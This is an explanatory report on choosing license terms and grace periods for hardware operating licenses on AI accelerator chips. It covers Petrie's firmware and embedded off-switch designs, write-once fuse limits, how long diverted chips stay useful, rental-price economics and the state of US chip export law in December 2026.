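# Choosing license duration and grace periods for AI accelerators

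## What an operating license for an AI chip is and why it expires

An operating license for an AI chip is a digitally signed message that lets one particular chip run for a limited time or amount of work. When the license runs out, the chip stops or slows down unless its owner has obtained another. Researchers have proposed such licenses since early 2024, mainly to counter smuggling and theft. A smuggled or stolen chip gets no new license and soon becomes useless.

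How soon a chip stops working without a renewal depends on the term, meaning how long each license lasts, which could be a day or a year. A shorter term cuts off a stolen chip sooner, but it also makes a lawful data center more dependent on the servers of the issuer (the body that signs the licenses). Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, each chip renews only when its license expires, and the expiry times are spread evenly across the term. If a thief takes one chip and the issuer immediately refuses to renew it, the thief can use it for an average of twelve hours under a one-day license or six months under a one-year license. If instead the issuer's servers fail for two days, all 10,000 chips stop within the first 24 hours under one-day licenses, while about 55 stop over the whole two days under one-year licenses.

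### Why a permit to ship is not enough

AI accelerators are processors designed to perform the huge number of parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's well-known H100. Developers install thousands of them in data centers, and a developer without them will struggle to build a leading model.

That makes them an obvious thing for a government to control. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. The purpose is to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier models with military and civilian uses, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security,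 a Washington think tank, lists more specific fears: mass surveillance, cyberattacks and novel biological weapons.

The main tool of these controls is the export license, a government's legal permission to ship a controlled item abroad. Officials review the buyer and the destination before the chip leaves, but the license doesn't physically restrict the chip afterward. If the buyer resells it to someone in a forbidden country, the resale is a crime, but the chip still works. Moving a chip to an unauthorized place or user, whether by smuggling, resale or theft, is called diversion. Under an export license, governments can respond to diversion only through investigators and courts.

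An operating license acts on the chip itself and continues to do so after the sale. It differs from an export license, which is permission to ship the chip and is what "license" nearly always means in American export rules. CNAS suggested that chips bound for countries with a high risk of diversion could carry an early form of operating license linked to the terms of their export license. The hope was that better enforcement on the chip would let the US government drop some of its broader controls, which reduce American chipmakers' sales.

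### The license cycle

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the most explicit design in the early literature. Petrie wanted a form of licensing that a firmware update could add to chips already sold. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and governs a chip.

1. The owner collects the device IDs of its chips and sends them to the issuer. The issuer may also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for.
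2. If the issuer finds that the owner is authorized, it makes a small file for each chip. The file holds the chip's device ID, a license number and an allowance of work. The issuer signs the file with a private key, a secret code that lets anyone with the matching public key confirm where the file came from.
3. The owner loads the file onto the chip. At startup the chip first verifies that its firmware is genuine, then searches its memory for a valid, unused license. The device ID must match its own. The license number must be higher than any it has used before. The allowance must be a sensible figure, and the signature must fit the issuer's public key, which sits inside the firmware.
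4. If the license passes, the chip records the number as used, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally.
5. The meter runs down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another license. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute until one arrives.

The device ID prevents an owner from using one license on thousands of chips, and the rising license number prevents them from reloading the same license forever. The signature prevents forgery as long as the private key stays secret. Petrie proposed that several regulators might have to sign each license, so that one stolen key would not be enough to forge one.

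Petrie's sample license allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, the timing pulses that pace a chip's work. At an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second, that is just under seven days of running time. Petrie treated the number of licenses per chip as adjustable, to limit owners' paperwork while keeping the ability to halt chips in an emergency, and did not recommend any particular license length.

Proposals differ on who should issue licenses. CNAS allowed for either the manufacturer or a regulator. Petrie thought manufacturers were a poor choice to decide who gets a license, since a company that refuses its own customers gets bad publicity, but saw no problem with a manufacturer's servers distributing licenses that a regulator had approved.

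An owner might break the license lock by loading old firmware that lacks the licensing step, tampering with the meter's wiring or disabling the part that halts the chip. To block old firmware, Petrie proposes a counter that only moves forward, so that the chip rejects earlier versions. The firmware design does not fully protect against physical attacks, though these may require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. Once its lock is broken, a chip runs indefinitely whatever its license term, so a shorter term improves enforcement only on chips whose lock still works.

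### Expiry compared with remote shutdown

A chip with an expiring license stops working unless it receives a new license before the old one expires. The alternative, letting every chip run and sending an "off" signal to the ones that go missing, fails if the signal doesn't arrive. Someone who has paid a smuggler for a server can keep it off the internet or put it behind a network that blocks the manufacturer's messages, and the chip will keep working. With an expiring license, the person who wants to use the chip has to make contact, rather than the government, which may not know where the chip is. The issuer revokes permission by declining to sign the next license.

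Expiring licenses also suit lawful owners who keep their machines offline. Some data centers are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks, usually for secrecy. The license is a file, so the chip never needs a live connection to the issuer. Petrie pointed out that the owner of an air-gapped site could send in its device IDs by email or through a web portal. Doing this once a year would take little work, but doing it every day would be a serious burden for a site designed to limit what comes in and out.

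A second argument for expiry concerns trust. If a chip obeys outside commands, foreign buyers have reason to worry about who else might gain control of it. CNAS argued that operating licenses need neither secret monitoring nor insecure "back doors", and Petrie expected owners to prefer occasional reporting to a system that gives regulators remote access. This seems right, but the issuer still has power over lawful users. Petrie counted that power as an advantage because regulators could delay all new licenses if a frontier AI system showed very dangerous capabilities. A foreign customer might see it as a reason to buy elsewhere. The length of the license matters here too, because withholding a new license has no effect until the current one runs out. An owner in a dispute with the issuer could have months to negotiate or go to court under a yearly license, but would have almost no time under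 a daily one.

Expiry stops a smuggled chip only if the issuer knows to refuse it a new license. Until then, a smuggler can keep obtaining licenses in the original buyer's name. In Petrie's account, the deception ends when, for instance, a random inspection finds chips missing and the regulator stops licensing them. The time from diversion to that refusal is the refusal lag. A diverted chip can keep working for at least that long, plus any time left on the license it already holds. If, hypothetically, the issuer took twelve months to notice, the chip could work for up to thirteen months with one-month licenses, or twelve months and a day with one-day licenses. Renewing thirty times as often would therefore save a month at most. If the issuer noticed within a day, the same change would cut the maximum from about a month to two days.

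### From the first proposals to 2026

Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed the idea in the CNAS report in January 2024, and Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed it in a separate paper the same month. Both papers surveyed a range of ways to build rules into chips. In April 2024, Petrie credited both groups with the mechanism he calls offline licensing and worked out the simplest version that might run on existing hardware.

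The techniques behind an operating license were not new. CNAS noted that iPhones already block unauthorized apps, that Google remotely verifies the chips in its data centers, and that some companies already sell hardware that depends on an operating license. But ordinary commercial versions don't have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that adding adequate hardware security would take 18 months in the best case and up to four years. Petrie was more optimistic about firmware, guessing that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, with deployment possible within a year.

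That year ended in the spring of 2025. As of December 2026, there is no public sign of an AI chip regime that uses operating licenses, so there is no operating record to help choose a good license term.

Industry practice has moved toward tracking instead. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, but it gave no starting date. The company's stated aim is to fight smuggling and diversion, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software monitors the condition of GPUs and helps confirm their identity and location. *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and cautions that it is not a remote shutdown system.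 An issuer could use evidence from such a tool to refuse a license renewal, but the tool alone would not stop the chip from running.

### The law in December 2026

The bill closest to the subject is the Chip Security Act, which is about finding diverted chips. Its wording has loosened over time. The May 2025 text, as reproduced by congress.wiki, gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification, a way to check roughly where a chip is, on exported chips. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) that August extended the deadline to a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to the advocacy group American Compass.

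Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quoted the main provisions of that March version. Within a year of enactment, exported chips would need a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count, so an exporter might comply without changing the chip. If a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, this must be reported to the Bureau of Industry and Security after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. These provisions don't require a chip to have an operating license or to stop working.

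The March version also calls for an assessment of "enhanced" mechanisms, due two years after enactment, and then gives the Secretary of Commerce up to two more years to require any that seem appropriate. Officials might choose to require an operating license then, but the requirement could come as late as four years after enactment, which Rehman thought was far too long to wait.

Even the feasibility of tracking chips is disputed. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm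 his account. The conversation he described was about locating chips, which is a more modest demand than licensing them.

The bill's best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported in July 2026 that a package of changes to the Senate's version would include the bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip bills on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the bills needed to join the package, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). As of December 4, the combined text had not yet come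 out, though it might within days, so its final wording could differ from the March version.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has also changed its export rules. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since November 19, closes a gap that let Chinese companies rent time on chips held lawfully in other countries. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center that supplies large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. They also need one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

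Every license in the bureau's summary of the rule is an export license, and none of the changes listed there would make a chip stop working. One provision comes close to regulating continued use. It requires data centers that were already serving such customers to obtain a license within 90 days or, in wording that Morrison Foerster quotes, "face future export restrictions". A data center that missed the deadline could lose access to new chips, but its installed chips would keep running.

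## What the license counts and how chip hardware limits its length

A 30-day license can run out on a date 30 days away, after the chip has spent 30 days switched on, or after the chip has done as much computation as it could in 30 days at full speed. These three limits coincide if the chip runs at full speed all month, but they can fall months apart for a smuggled chip.

### Calendar time, powered-on time and computation

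Suppose a smuggler gets a chip just after it receives a 30-day license, then leaves it unplugged in a warehouse for three months while looking for a buyer. A calendar license would expire in the warehouse, and the buyer would get a chip that won't run. A license that counts clock cycles or computation would not expire there, because neither count advances while the chip is off. The buyer could then use the full 30 days, as long as the chip can store its remaining balance without power.

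Calendar time therefore looks best against smuggling, but it is awkward for a chip to measure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a design study for rule-enforcing chips, lists accurate timekeeping among its requirements. A calendar license also needs a clock that the owner cannot stop, slow or set back. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a battery inside the chip's enclosure to keep protective circuits running through reboots, shipping and storage.

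Petrie's 2024 firmware design avoids the problem by counting clock cycles. Every AI chip can count them, and they closely track running time, which is simple to regulate. A chip probably also has several clocks, so it can compare their readings to check for tampering. If the readings disagree, the chip might cancel the rest of its license, so a false alarm would lose more running time under a long license than under a short one.

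A license can also count computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes budgets in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training, so that a developer could not finish a very large training run without returning for approval. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a narrower version that requires a license only for certain activities, such as very large training runs.

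A computation budget only loosely limits how long a stolen chip works. For a chip that can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the H100's peak at a common level of precision, a budget for 30 days at full speed is about 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. If the chip averages 40 percent of its peak, that budget lasts 75 days, and a thief with only light work for the chip could make it last much longer.

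Operations are also harder to count securely. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the H100 already has operation counters that designers could adapt for licensing, but the survey also cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. O'Gara and colleagues pointed out that users can reset today's performance counters, so a licensing meter would need stronger protection. It would also have to count more than just floating-point operations, or the owner could move some work to the chip's integer units.

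*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, gives each license both a computation budget and a time window, and the chip halts when either runs out. In the warehouse example, the time window would run out first. The hardware also caps the budget of any license, so one license signed by mistake could not keep a chip unlocked for years. The drawback is that the chip needs both a secure meter and a secure clock.

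### How long 10<sup>15</sup> cycles last

Petrie's sample license has no stated clock speed, so the figure of just under seven days assumes 1.7 billion cycles a second (1.7 GHz). At 1.8 GHz, the license lasts 10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (1.8 × 10<sup>9</sup>), or about 556,000 seconds, which is about 6.4 days of running.

An owner could stretch the license further by slowing the chip down. At 1.2 GHz the license would last 9.6 days, though the chip would do about a third less work each day than at 1.8 GHz. A chip that is switched on but idle still uses up cycles, which wastes the license. To set a term in days, an issuer therefore has to pick a reference speed. At 1.8 GHz, a 30-day license needs about 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles and a one-year license about 5.7 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

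All of these figures assume that the chip stays on. If it loses power, the license can end much sooner.

### What happens when the chip loses power

In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip loses the rest of its current license when someone turns it off. Saving the unused part would require memory that only the chip can rewrite. Otherwise, an owner could copy the memory while most of the license was left and restore that copy whenever the license ran low. When the chip starts again, it needs another unused license, which it can load from its own storage if the owner put one there in advance.

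*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a stricter design for future chips. The design puts thousands of small security blocks throughout the chip, each controlling an essential component, such as a piece of the addition circuitry or a switch that routes data. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits.

1. When the power comes on, the block sets its allowance to zero.
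2. It generates a nonce, a random number meant for a single use, and the chip's owner passes this number to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs a license that is valid only for that number.
4. The block verifies the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation that the block lets through reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

The random number partly replaces a clock. The block can't determine the date, but a license that matches its current number must have been signed after the block generated that number. A license from before the last power cut matches an old number and no longer works. Because the meter counts operations, a "daily" license in this design provides enough operations for a day of heavy use.

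In both designs, unplugging a chip to move it ends its current license, however much time the license had left. A thief can expect an average of six months' use from a one-year license only if the license remains valid after the theft.

The term still matters in some important cases. A data center that secretly rents its servers to a forbidden customer never has to unplug them, so the license runs to its end. Under the 2024 design, a chip can restart on stored licenses. Even under the 2025 design, a smuggler may be able to get renewals in the original buyer's name, because a random number proves that a request is recent but doesn't show where the chip is.

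Designers could also preserve the license balance when the chip loses power. O'Gara and colleagues described a counter that the chip copies, perhaps once an hour, to flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. A capacitor would supply enough energy for a last save when the power fails. Without it, an owner could cut the power just before each save and gain almost an hour of unrecorded use each time, unless the chip added a fixed amount to its recorded use at every startup. Such a counter would keep lawful owners from losing a whole license when the power fails, but it would do the same for smugglers, so the license term would again determine how long a moved chip keeps running.

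### What restarts cost lawful owners

Lawful owners restart chips too, often because something has broken. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, a server is interrupted once every 435 days, or about four times in five years. If each server holds eight GPUs, the job has about nine interruptions a day. Not every interruption requires cutting the power, so fewer licenses would be lost, but planned maintenance would add to the number.

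Under the 2024 design, a chip with a spare license in storage can restart without contacting anyone, but it loses the time left on its old license. If restarts happen at random, the average loss is half the license's length, or about three days for Petrie's sample license and six months for a one-year license. The issuer can replace the lost time with almost no effort, but each replacement takes up space in the chip's permanent record of used licenses.

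The 2025 design adds more downtime after a restart, because the chip can't work until the issuer has signed its new random numbers. The delay depends on how quickly the issuer signs. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a field study of H100 and A100 GPUs, found an expected time of 0.3 hours (18 minutes) to service a failed server. An automatic signature that arrives within seconds would add almost nothing to that. If a person at the regulator took a day to approve each restart, the server would be out of use for about 80 times as long.

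A longer license protects only chips that stay on. Petrie suggested licenses lasting days so that chips could keep working through a network failure. After a power cut at a large site, however, tens of thousands of chips would need new signatures at once, even if they had all received yearly licenses the day before.

### How write-once memory limits the number of licenses

O'Gara and colleagues left open how much use each license should allow. In the 2024 design, the chip's memory sets a minimum, because the chip must record used licenses in a form the owner cannot undo. Petrie prefers to store this record in eFuses, tiny fuses that the chip can burn once and never restore, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits.

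If each license burns one bit, a chip can never use more licenses than it has bits. Five years is about 1,826 days, so the shortest average term is

D = 1,826 days ÷ number of bits.

| Write-once bits | Shortest average term over five years |
|---|---|
| 20 | 91 days |
| 100 | 18 days |
| 128 | 14 days |
| 328 | 5.6 days |
| 2,000 | 1 day, with 174 bits to spare |

Petrie's sample license, at 6.4 days, would need about 284 bits to keep a chip running for five years. That fits on a chip with several hundred free bits, but not on one with a few dozen. If there are too few bits, Petrie proposes allowing more use per license. Chips that stay in service longer also need longer licenses. With 100 bits, licenses must average 29 days to cover eight years, compared with 18 days to cover five.

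Each license needs its own bit because a burned fuse can't be unburned. In ordinary binary, twenty bits could count past a million, but counting that way turns some ones back into zeros. Going from three to four, for example, changes 011 to 100. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* therefore requires a layout in which each step forward burns one more bit. The specification belongs to Caliptra, an open design for the security hardware in data-center processors, including GPUs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025).

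Caliptra gives some idea of how much write-once memory a modern chip might have. It allots 128 bits to the version counter for its main firmware, and a license counter of the same size would be enough for 14-day licenses. CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification* sets aside another 984 bits for a chipmaker's own non-secret data and lets the chipmaker add more. Because fuses sometimes fail to register as burned, CHIPS Alliance recommends storing each bit of a counter three times, so a license counter that filled all 984 bits would have 328 steps, or one every 5.6 days. Weekly licenses therefore look possible on such a chip, but they would take up most of this space, which chipmakers also want for other things. Daily licenses would need extra fuses.

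Restarts tighten the limit, since each one can burn a bit before the license expires. Four restarts in five years would leave 16 of 20 bits for ordinary renewals and raise the shortest safe term from 91 days to 114. A 20-bit chip restarted every month would burn its last bit within 20 months, even if each license nominally lasted a year.

Running out of bits is a more serious problem for licenses than for firmware versions. When a Caliptra version counter is full, the chip still rejects firmware below the highest version it can record and otherwise works normally. A chip with a full license counter could not accept a new license without also accepting old ones, so no issuer could safely unlock it even though the processor still worked. A sensible issuer would therefore keep some bits in reserve.

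The limit applies to the average term, so the issuer can make some licenses shorter than others. With 100 bits, it could issue weekly licenses for the first year, when it knows least about a buyer, and have 48 bits left for the other four years. Those would be enough for 30-day licenses if the chip never restarted early.

### Designs that need no record of old licenses

The random numbers in Petrie's 2025 design remove the memory limit. A block doesn't need to keep a record of old licenses if none of them will match its next number. With 128-bit numbers, the chance that a new one matches any of 36 trillion earlier ones is about one in 10<sup>25</sup>. Even 10,000 blocks would occupy only about 0.5 percent of an H100-sized chip. The 2024 paper had a simpler version for chips without secure memory, in which the chip sends a request containing random data each time it starts.

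The drawback of the 2025 design is that information has to travel both ways at every renewal. In the 2024 design, an issuer that knows a chip's device ID can prepare its licenses in advance. In the 2025 design, the chip must first send out its random numbers, about 10 kilobytes in all, and Petrie acknowledged that owners of air-gapped data centers might worry about secrets leaking out with them. A site with 10,000 chips would send out roughly 100 megabytes per renewal. Daily licenses would mean inspecting about 36 gigabytes of outgoing random-looking data a year, compared with 1.2 gigabytes for monthly licenses.

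Random number generators are also hard to verify. Petrie therefore sketched some blocks that use a counter instead, which brings back the memory limit. Each license burns one antifuse, a connection that starts open and closes permanently under high voltage. Petrie estimated that 2,000 bits would be enough for daily licenses over five years, with 174 bits left over for about 35 restarts a year. But every block needs its own counter, so a chip with 1,000 such blocks would need two million antifuses. The high voltage also comes from outside the block, so an attacker who disabled it might be able to stop the block from recording used licenses.

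### Why licenses without cryptography would be monthly

Another of Petrie's variants uses no cryptography, so it would still work if someone broke the signature method, for instance with a quantum computer. Before the chip leaves a trusted facility, the manufacturer stores 10,000 secret random bits in each block and gives the issuer a copy. When the block needs a license, its random number selects 50 positions in the secret, and the license consists of the bits at those positions.

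Each license reveals 50 bits of the secret, which the owner can read and save. A chip licensed monthly for five years would need 60 licenses, and Petrie allowed for roughly 100, assuming that owners don't restart the chips often. In the worst case, where no position comes up twice, 100 licenses reveal 5,000 bits, or half the secret. An attacker who has saved them all would know about 25 of the 50 bits in the next request and have to guess the other 25. That leaves 2<sup>25</sup> combinations, about 34 million. With a built-in delay of one second per attempt, trying them all would take about a year.

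Daily licenses would defeat this protection. In the worst case, they would expose the whole secret after 200 days. The leak would be a little slower if requests repeated some positions by chance, but after a year an attacker would still know about 84 percent of the bits. Only eight of the 50 bits in a typical request would then be unknown, leaving 256 combinations, and an attacker making one guess a second could try them all in about four minutes.

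A larger secret would fix the problem but take more memory. To support daily licenses for five years and still keep half the bits hidden in the worst case, each block would need about 183,000 secret bits instead of 10,000. Petrie's alternative is to mix different kinds of blocks on one chip. Blocks with signatures could require a license every day, and blocks without cryptography could require one every month. Someone who learned to forge the daily signatures would still lose the use of the chip when the monthly allowance ran out or the power went off.

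## How long a diverted chip stays useful

Use after diversion is the total time a diverted chip keeps working. For a chip whose lock holds, there is an upper limit:

use after diversion ≤ L + r + S × D + g.

The time a diverted chip stays useful has four consecutive parts. The first is the refusal lag, L, during which the issuer still renews the license. The second is r, the time left on the current license when the issuer starts to refuse. The chip can then use its S stored licenses, each with a term of D, and finally the grace period, g. Suppose the issuer takes 60 days to start refusing, licenses last 30 days, the chip has one stored license, and the grace period is three days. The chip can run for at most 60 + 30 + 30 + 3 = 123 days.

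The real figure will often be lower. The refusal lag and any calendar license keep running while the chip sits idle during shipping. Unplugging the chip also cuts r to zero under both of Petrie's designs. A chip stolen from a delivery truck before its owner has loaded a first license may never run for the thieves.

### What remains of the current license

The time left, r, is at most the full term D, which happens if the issuer starts refusing renewals just after granting one. If the owner renews only at expiry, r falls steadily from D to zero and then jumps back to D, so a cutoff at a random moment leaves D/2 on average.

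Sensible owners would renew a little early in case something goes wrong. If they renew a D-day license with m days left and the new license replaces the old one, the time left falls from D to m between renewals, so it averages (D + m)/2. For a 30-day license renewed ten days early, the average is 20 days instead of 15.

This assumes the owner gives up the last ten days of the old license. In Petrie's 2025 design, a new license adds to any unused allowance. The time left then falls from D + m to m, with an average of D/2 + m. In the same example, the average is 25 days and the maximum is 40. An issuer could avoid this by making each license replace the previous one.

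The averages assume that chips are stolen at random times. An employee who knows the renewal schedule can take a chip the day after a renewal, so an issuer that wants a firm limit should plan for the maximum useful time.

### Thieves and dishonest buyers

Burglars who steal a rack of servers from a data center can't request new licenses in the owner's name, so the refusal lag is effectively zero, even if the owner doesn't notice the theft for days and the issuer learns of it later still. The burglars get only what is left of the current license, plus any stored licenses and grace period. How long the chips stay useful therefore depends almost entirely on the license term.

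That changes if they have an accomplice inside. Petrie expected owners to automate most of the reporting and license loading, and an automated system might keep requesting licenses for a chip that is no longer in its rack. The accomplice could forward those licenses until someone took the chip off the list.

A licensed buyer who secretly resells chips is much harder to stop. The buyer's account is in good standing, the license applications look normal, and the customer abroad needs only the license files. The random numbers in the 2025 design don't prevent this, because the reseller can pass them along. Petrie suggested that lawful owners who lose their network connection could send the numbers and licenses by satellite or carry them on storage devices, but smugglers could do the same. The numbers from 1,000 chips total about ten megabytes, which fits on any memory card.

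The table compares the two cases, with no stored licenses and no grace period. For illustration, it assumes that the issuer takes a year to stop renewing the resold chip's license and that a chip works for five years.

| Term | Maximum use of a stolen chip (share of five years) | Maximum use of a resold chip (share of five years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day (0.05%) | 366 days (20.0%) |
| 7 days | 7 days (0.4%) | 372 days (20.4%) |
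| 30 days | 30 days (1.6%) | 395 days (21.6%) |
| 90 days | 90 days (4.9%) | 455 days (24.9%) |
| 365 days | 365 days (20.0%) | 730 days (40.0%) |

Cutting the term from 90 days to seven removes 83 days of possible use in both cases, which is 92 percent of the total for the stolen chip and 18 percent for the resold chip. Only a shorter refusal lag can bring the resold chip's total below a year, however short the term is.

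A yearly license is a poor choice in either case because it gives a thief up to a fifth of the chip's life and a reseller two years instead of one.

### What the remaining time is worth

How much a thief or reseller gains depends on what people would pay for those days. The open rental market gives a rough answer.

Nvidia publishes no list prices for its data-center chips. IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025), a price guide updated in October 2026, gives $27,000 to $40,000 for an H100 and $30,000 to $50,000 for a B200, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Another IntuitionLabs guide gives $25,000 to $31,000 for an H100 as of August. The first guide also cites the data company Silicon Data, which put rents at neoclouds on October 10 at $2.82 an hour for an H100 and $5.93 for a B200.

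The next table uses those rents and assumes purchase prices of $30,000 for the H100 and $40,000 for the B200. It shows the most rent a stolen chip could replace before its license ran out, if someone used it around the clock.

| Term | H100 rent (share of purchase price) | B200 rent (share of purchase price) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $68 (0.2%) | $142 (0.4%) |
| 7 days | $474 (1.6%) | $996 (2.5%) |
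| 30 days | $2,030 (6.8%) | $4,270 (11%) |
| 90 days | $6,091 (20%) | $12,809 (32%) |
| 365 days | $24,703 (82%) | $51,947 (130%) |

A stolen chip is worth very little with a seven-day license, but a stolen B200 with a one-year license could save its holder more in rental fees than the chip costs to buy.

With a one-year refusal lag, a resold H100 earns 83 percent of its purchase price in rent under daily licenses and 103 percent under 90-day licenses. An H100 takes 443 days to cover its purchase price at this rent, so a longer term could be barely enough for it to do so. A B200 takes 281 days, so a year of renewals is more than enough under any term.

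These percentages depend on rental prices, which are volatile. The H100 index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. H100 rents then rose 22 percent in a month, to $3.28 on September 7, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The price also depends on how it is measured. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The B200's rent has changed the most. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put it at $9.52 an hour on November 28. At that rate, 90 days of use is worth 51 percent of the purchase price, rather than 32 percent.

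Rent overstates what a thief would gain, because it also pays for electricity, cooling, the rest of the server and staff, and few chips work around the clock. *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期*, a CFi.CN news item from December 4, 2026, put the B200's rent at $8.92 an hour. At that rent, a $40,000 chip in constant use would cover its purchase price in about six months, but the item said that cloud companies take about nine months to recover their investment.

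However, a customer that can't legally rent advanced chips may pay well above the market rate, and the November 2026 US rule on remote access will probably create more such customers. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, noted that the price of AI output fell during 2026 as GPU rents rose. A smuggler's customer that sells AI services would therefore earn less from each chip, while one that uses the chips for its own projects would save more by not renting.

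The first months of a chip's life are also worth more than the last. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September 2026 study from a company that tracks GPU rents, estimated hourly prices for contracts of different lengths. For a B200, the hourly price is 98 percent of the one-month rate under a one-year contract but only 54 percent under a five-year contract. The first year therefore accounts for about 36 percent of the rent over five years, but only 20 percent of the time. For an H100, the first year accounts for about 29 percent of the rent. Ornn cautioned that its long-term prices are analysts' estimates, not actual offers. Still, a thief who takes a new chip with a one-year license gets a larger share of the chip's value than of its lifetime.

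Everything so far assumes that the chip stops completely when its license expires, but O'Gara and colleagues also considered chips that only slow down. Slowing down would disrupt lawful owners less, but it could undo the effect of a short term. A chip that drops to 20 percent speed after 90 days would do another 347 days' worth of full-speed work over the rest of its five years, almost four times as much as it did under the license. Even at 5 percent speed, it would nearly double the total work the thief gets from it. For chips that slow down, the reduced speed may matter more than the license term.

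### Whether expiry would deter smuggling

So far expiry has limited the damage after a diversion. Its supporters also hope that it would prevent some diversions altogether, by making the chips hard to sell. The argument needs three premises:

1. Buyers know that the chip will stop.
2. They can't extend its license.
3. They value the chip by the use they expect to get from it.

If all three hold, a smuggled chip with a week left should sell for about the value of a week's use, and most smuggling would not pay.

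Buyers would surely hear about a licensing rule, since it would be public and lawful owners would have to follow it. But they couldn't easily know how long a particular chip will keep getting renewals, because switching it on shows only that it has a license today. Suppose half the H100s on a black market will run for another year and half will stop within a week. If buyers can't tell them apart and value use at the October rent, they might pay about $12,600 for either kind, even for a stolen chip with only $474 of use left. Buyers would learn to pay by the month instead, but deterrence would be weak until they did and thieves learned of the lower prices.

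The weakest premise is that buyers can't extend the license. This is true of a thief with no inside help, but a licensed reseller can offer renewals as part of the deal and charge for each one. A buyer who defeats the lock needs no renewals, whatever the term. A shorter term still makes the reseller's business harder to run. Over a year, 90-day licenses require about four false applications per chip, while seven-day licenses require 52. Each application gives the issuer another chance to check the chip, and the customer depends on the reseller to keep applying.

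A company that runs AI services for profit would probably value a diverted chip by the number of days it stays useful. A government project or a lab facing a deadline might pay far more than the rental value for a few useful weeks, especially if it has no lawful way to get the computing power.

The argument also has an unstated fourth premise, that the lower price no longer covers the seller's costs. A reseller has to buy the chips first, and a server with eight H100s costs $250,000 to $320,000, according to IntuitionLabs. Even a fairly long term can therefore make resale unprofitable if the issuer stops renewals quickly. But a thief pays nothing for the server, and with 90-day licenses it could still save up to $48,700 in rent, which may be enough to tempt someone. With seven-day licenses the most it could save is about $3,800, and few people would risk prison for that.

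Even completely successful licensing would deter trade only in chips that have the lock. Smugglers could turn to older chips without it, which stay useful for a surprisingly long time. Ornn found that customers were renting 90 percent of the listed capacity of A100s, the generation before the H100, in September 2026, up from 74 percent in March. It estimated that the price for a five-year A100 contract, which would end when the design was more than eleven years old, was still 80 percent of the one-month price. Petrie acknowledged that new accelerators take years to design and longer to displace old ones. In the early years of a licensing regime, license expiry might mostly raise the black-market price of chips without the lock.

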